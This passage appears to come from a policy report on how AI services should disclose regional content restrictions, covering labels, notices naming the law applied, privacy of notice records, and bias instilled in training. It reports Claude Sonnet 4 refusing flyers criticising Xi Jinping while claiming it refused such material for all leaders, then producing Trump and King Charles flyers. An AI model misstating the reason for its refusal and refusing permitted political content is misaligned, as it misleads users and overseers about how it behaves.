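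Labels interfere less than changes to the content. A reader can ignore a note about violence, but the audience for *Together* had no way of knowing that a character's sex had been changed. Labels can still do harm if they single out a group. A warning that a story contains a same-sex couple implies that such couples warrant a warning, even if the story itself is unchanged.

Users should be told when a legal restriction changes an answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already promises this for ChatGPT, but the Oversight Board also wants the notice to name the country and the restriction, and to say whether the restriction comes from a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure. Meta set a precedent in 2024 by starting to tell users when it had removed a post at a government's request.

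These notices should come from the software that applies the regional rule, not from the model, because the software can attach a fixed message that accurately reflects the rule it applied. A model's account of its own refusal can be wrong even when it sounds like policy. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and some of its refusals claimed that it made no such material about any political leader. It then produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

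Notices that tell users why an answer was withheld could also create a record of who asked about forbidden subjects. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes how police can already ask an AI company to identify the people who typed a particular prompt. The company can hand over only what it has kept, so a service that shows these notices should avoid storing a record of them under the user's name.

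Disclosure works worst for changes made in training. If a developer tunes a model to favour a ruling family, or the model learns that tone from state media, no specific sentence has been removed, so there is no place to put a notice. The only way to find such a difference is to ask the same questions under each country's settings and in each language, and compare the answers. Companies could publish those comparisons and match each difference to a written rule, and they would need to explain or fix any difference that has no rule behind it.
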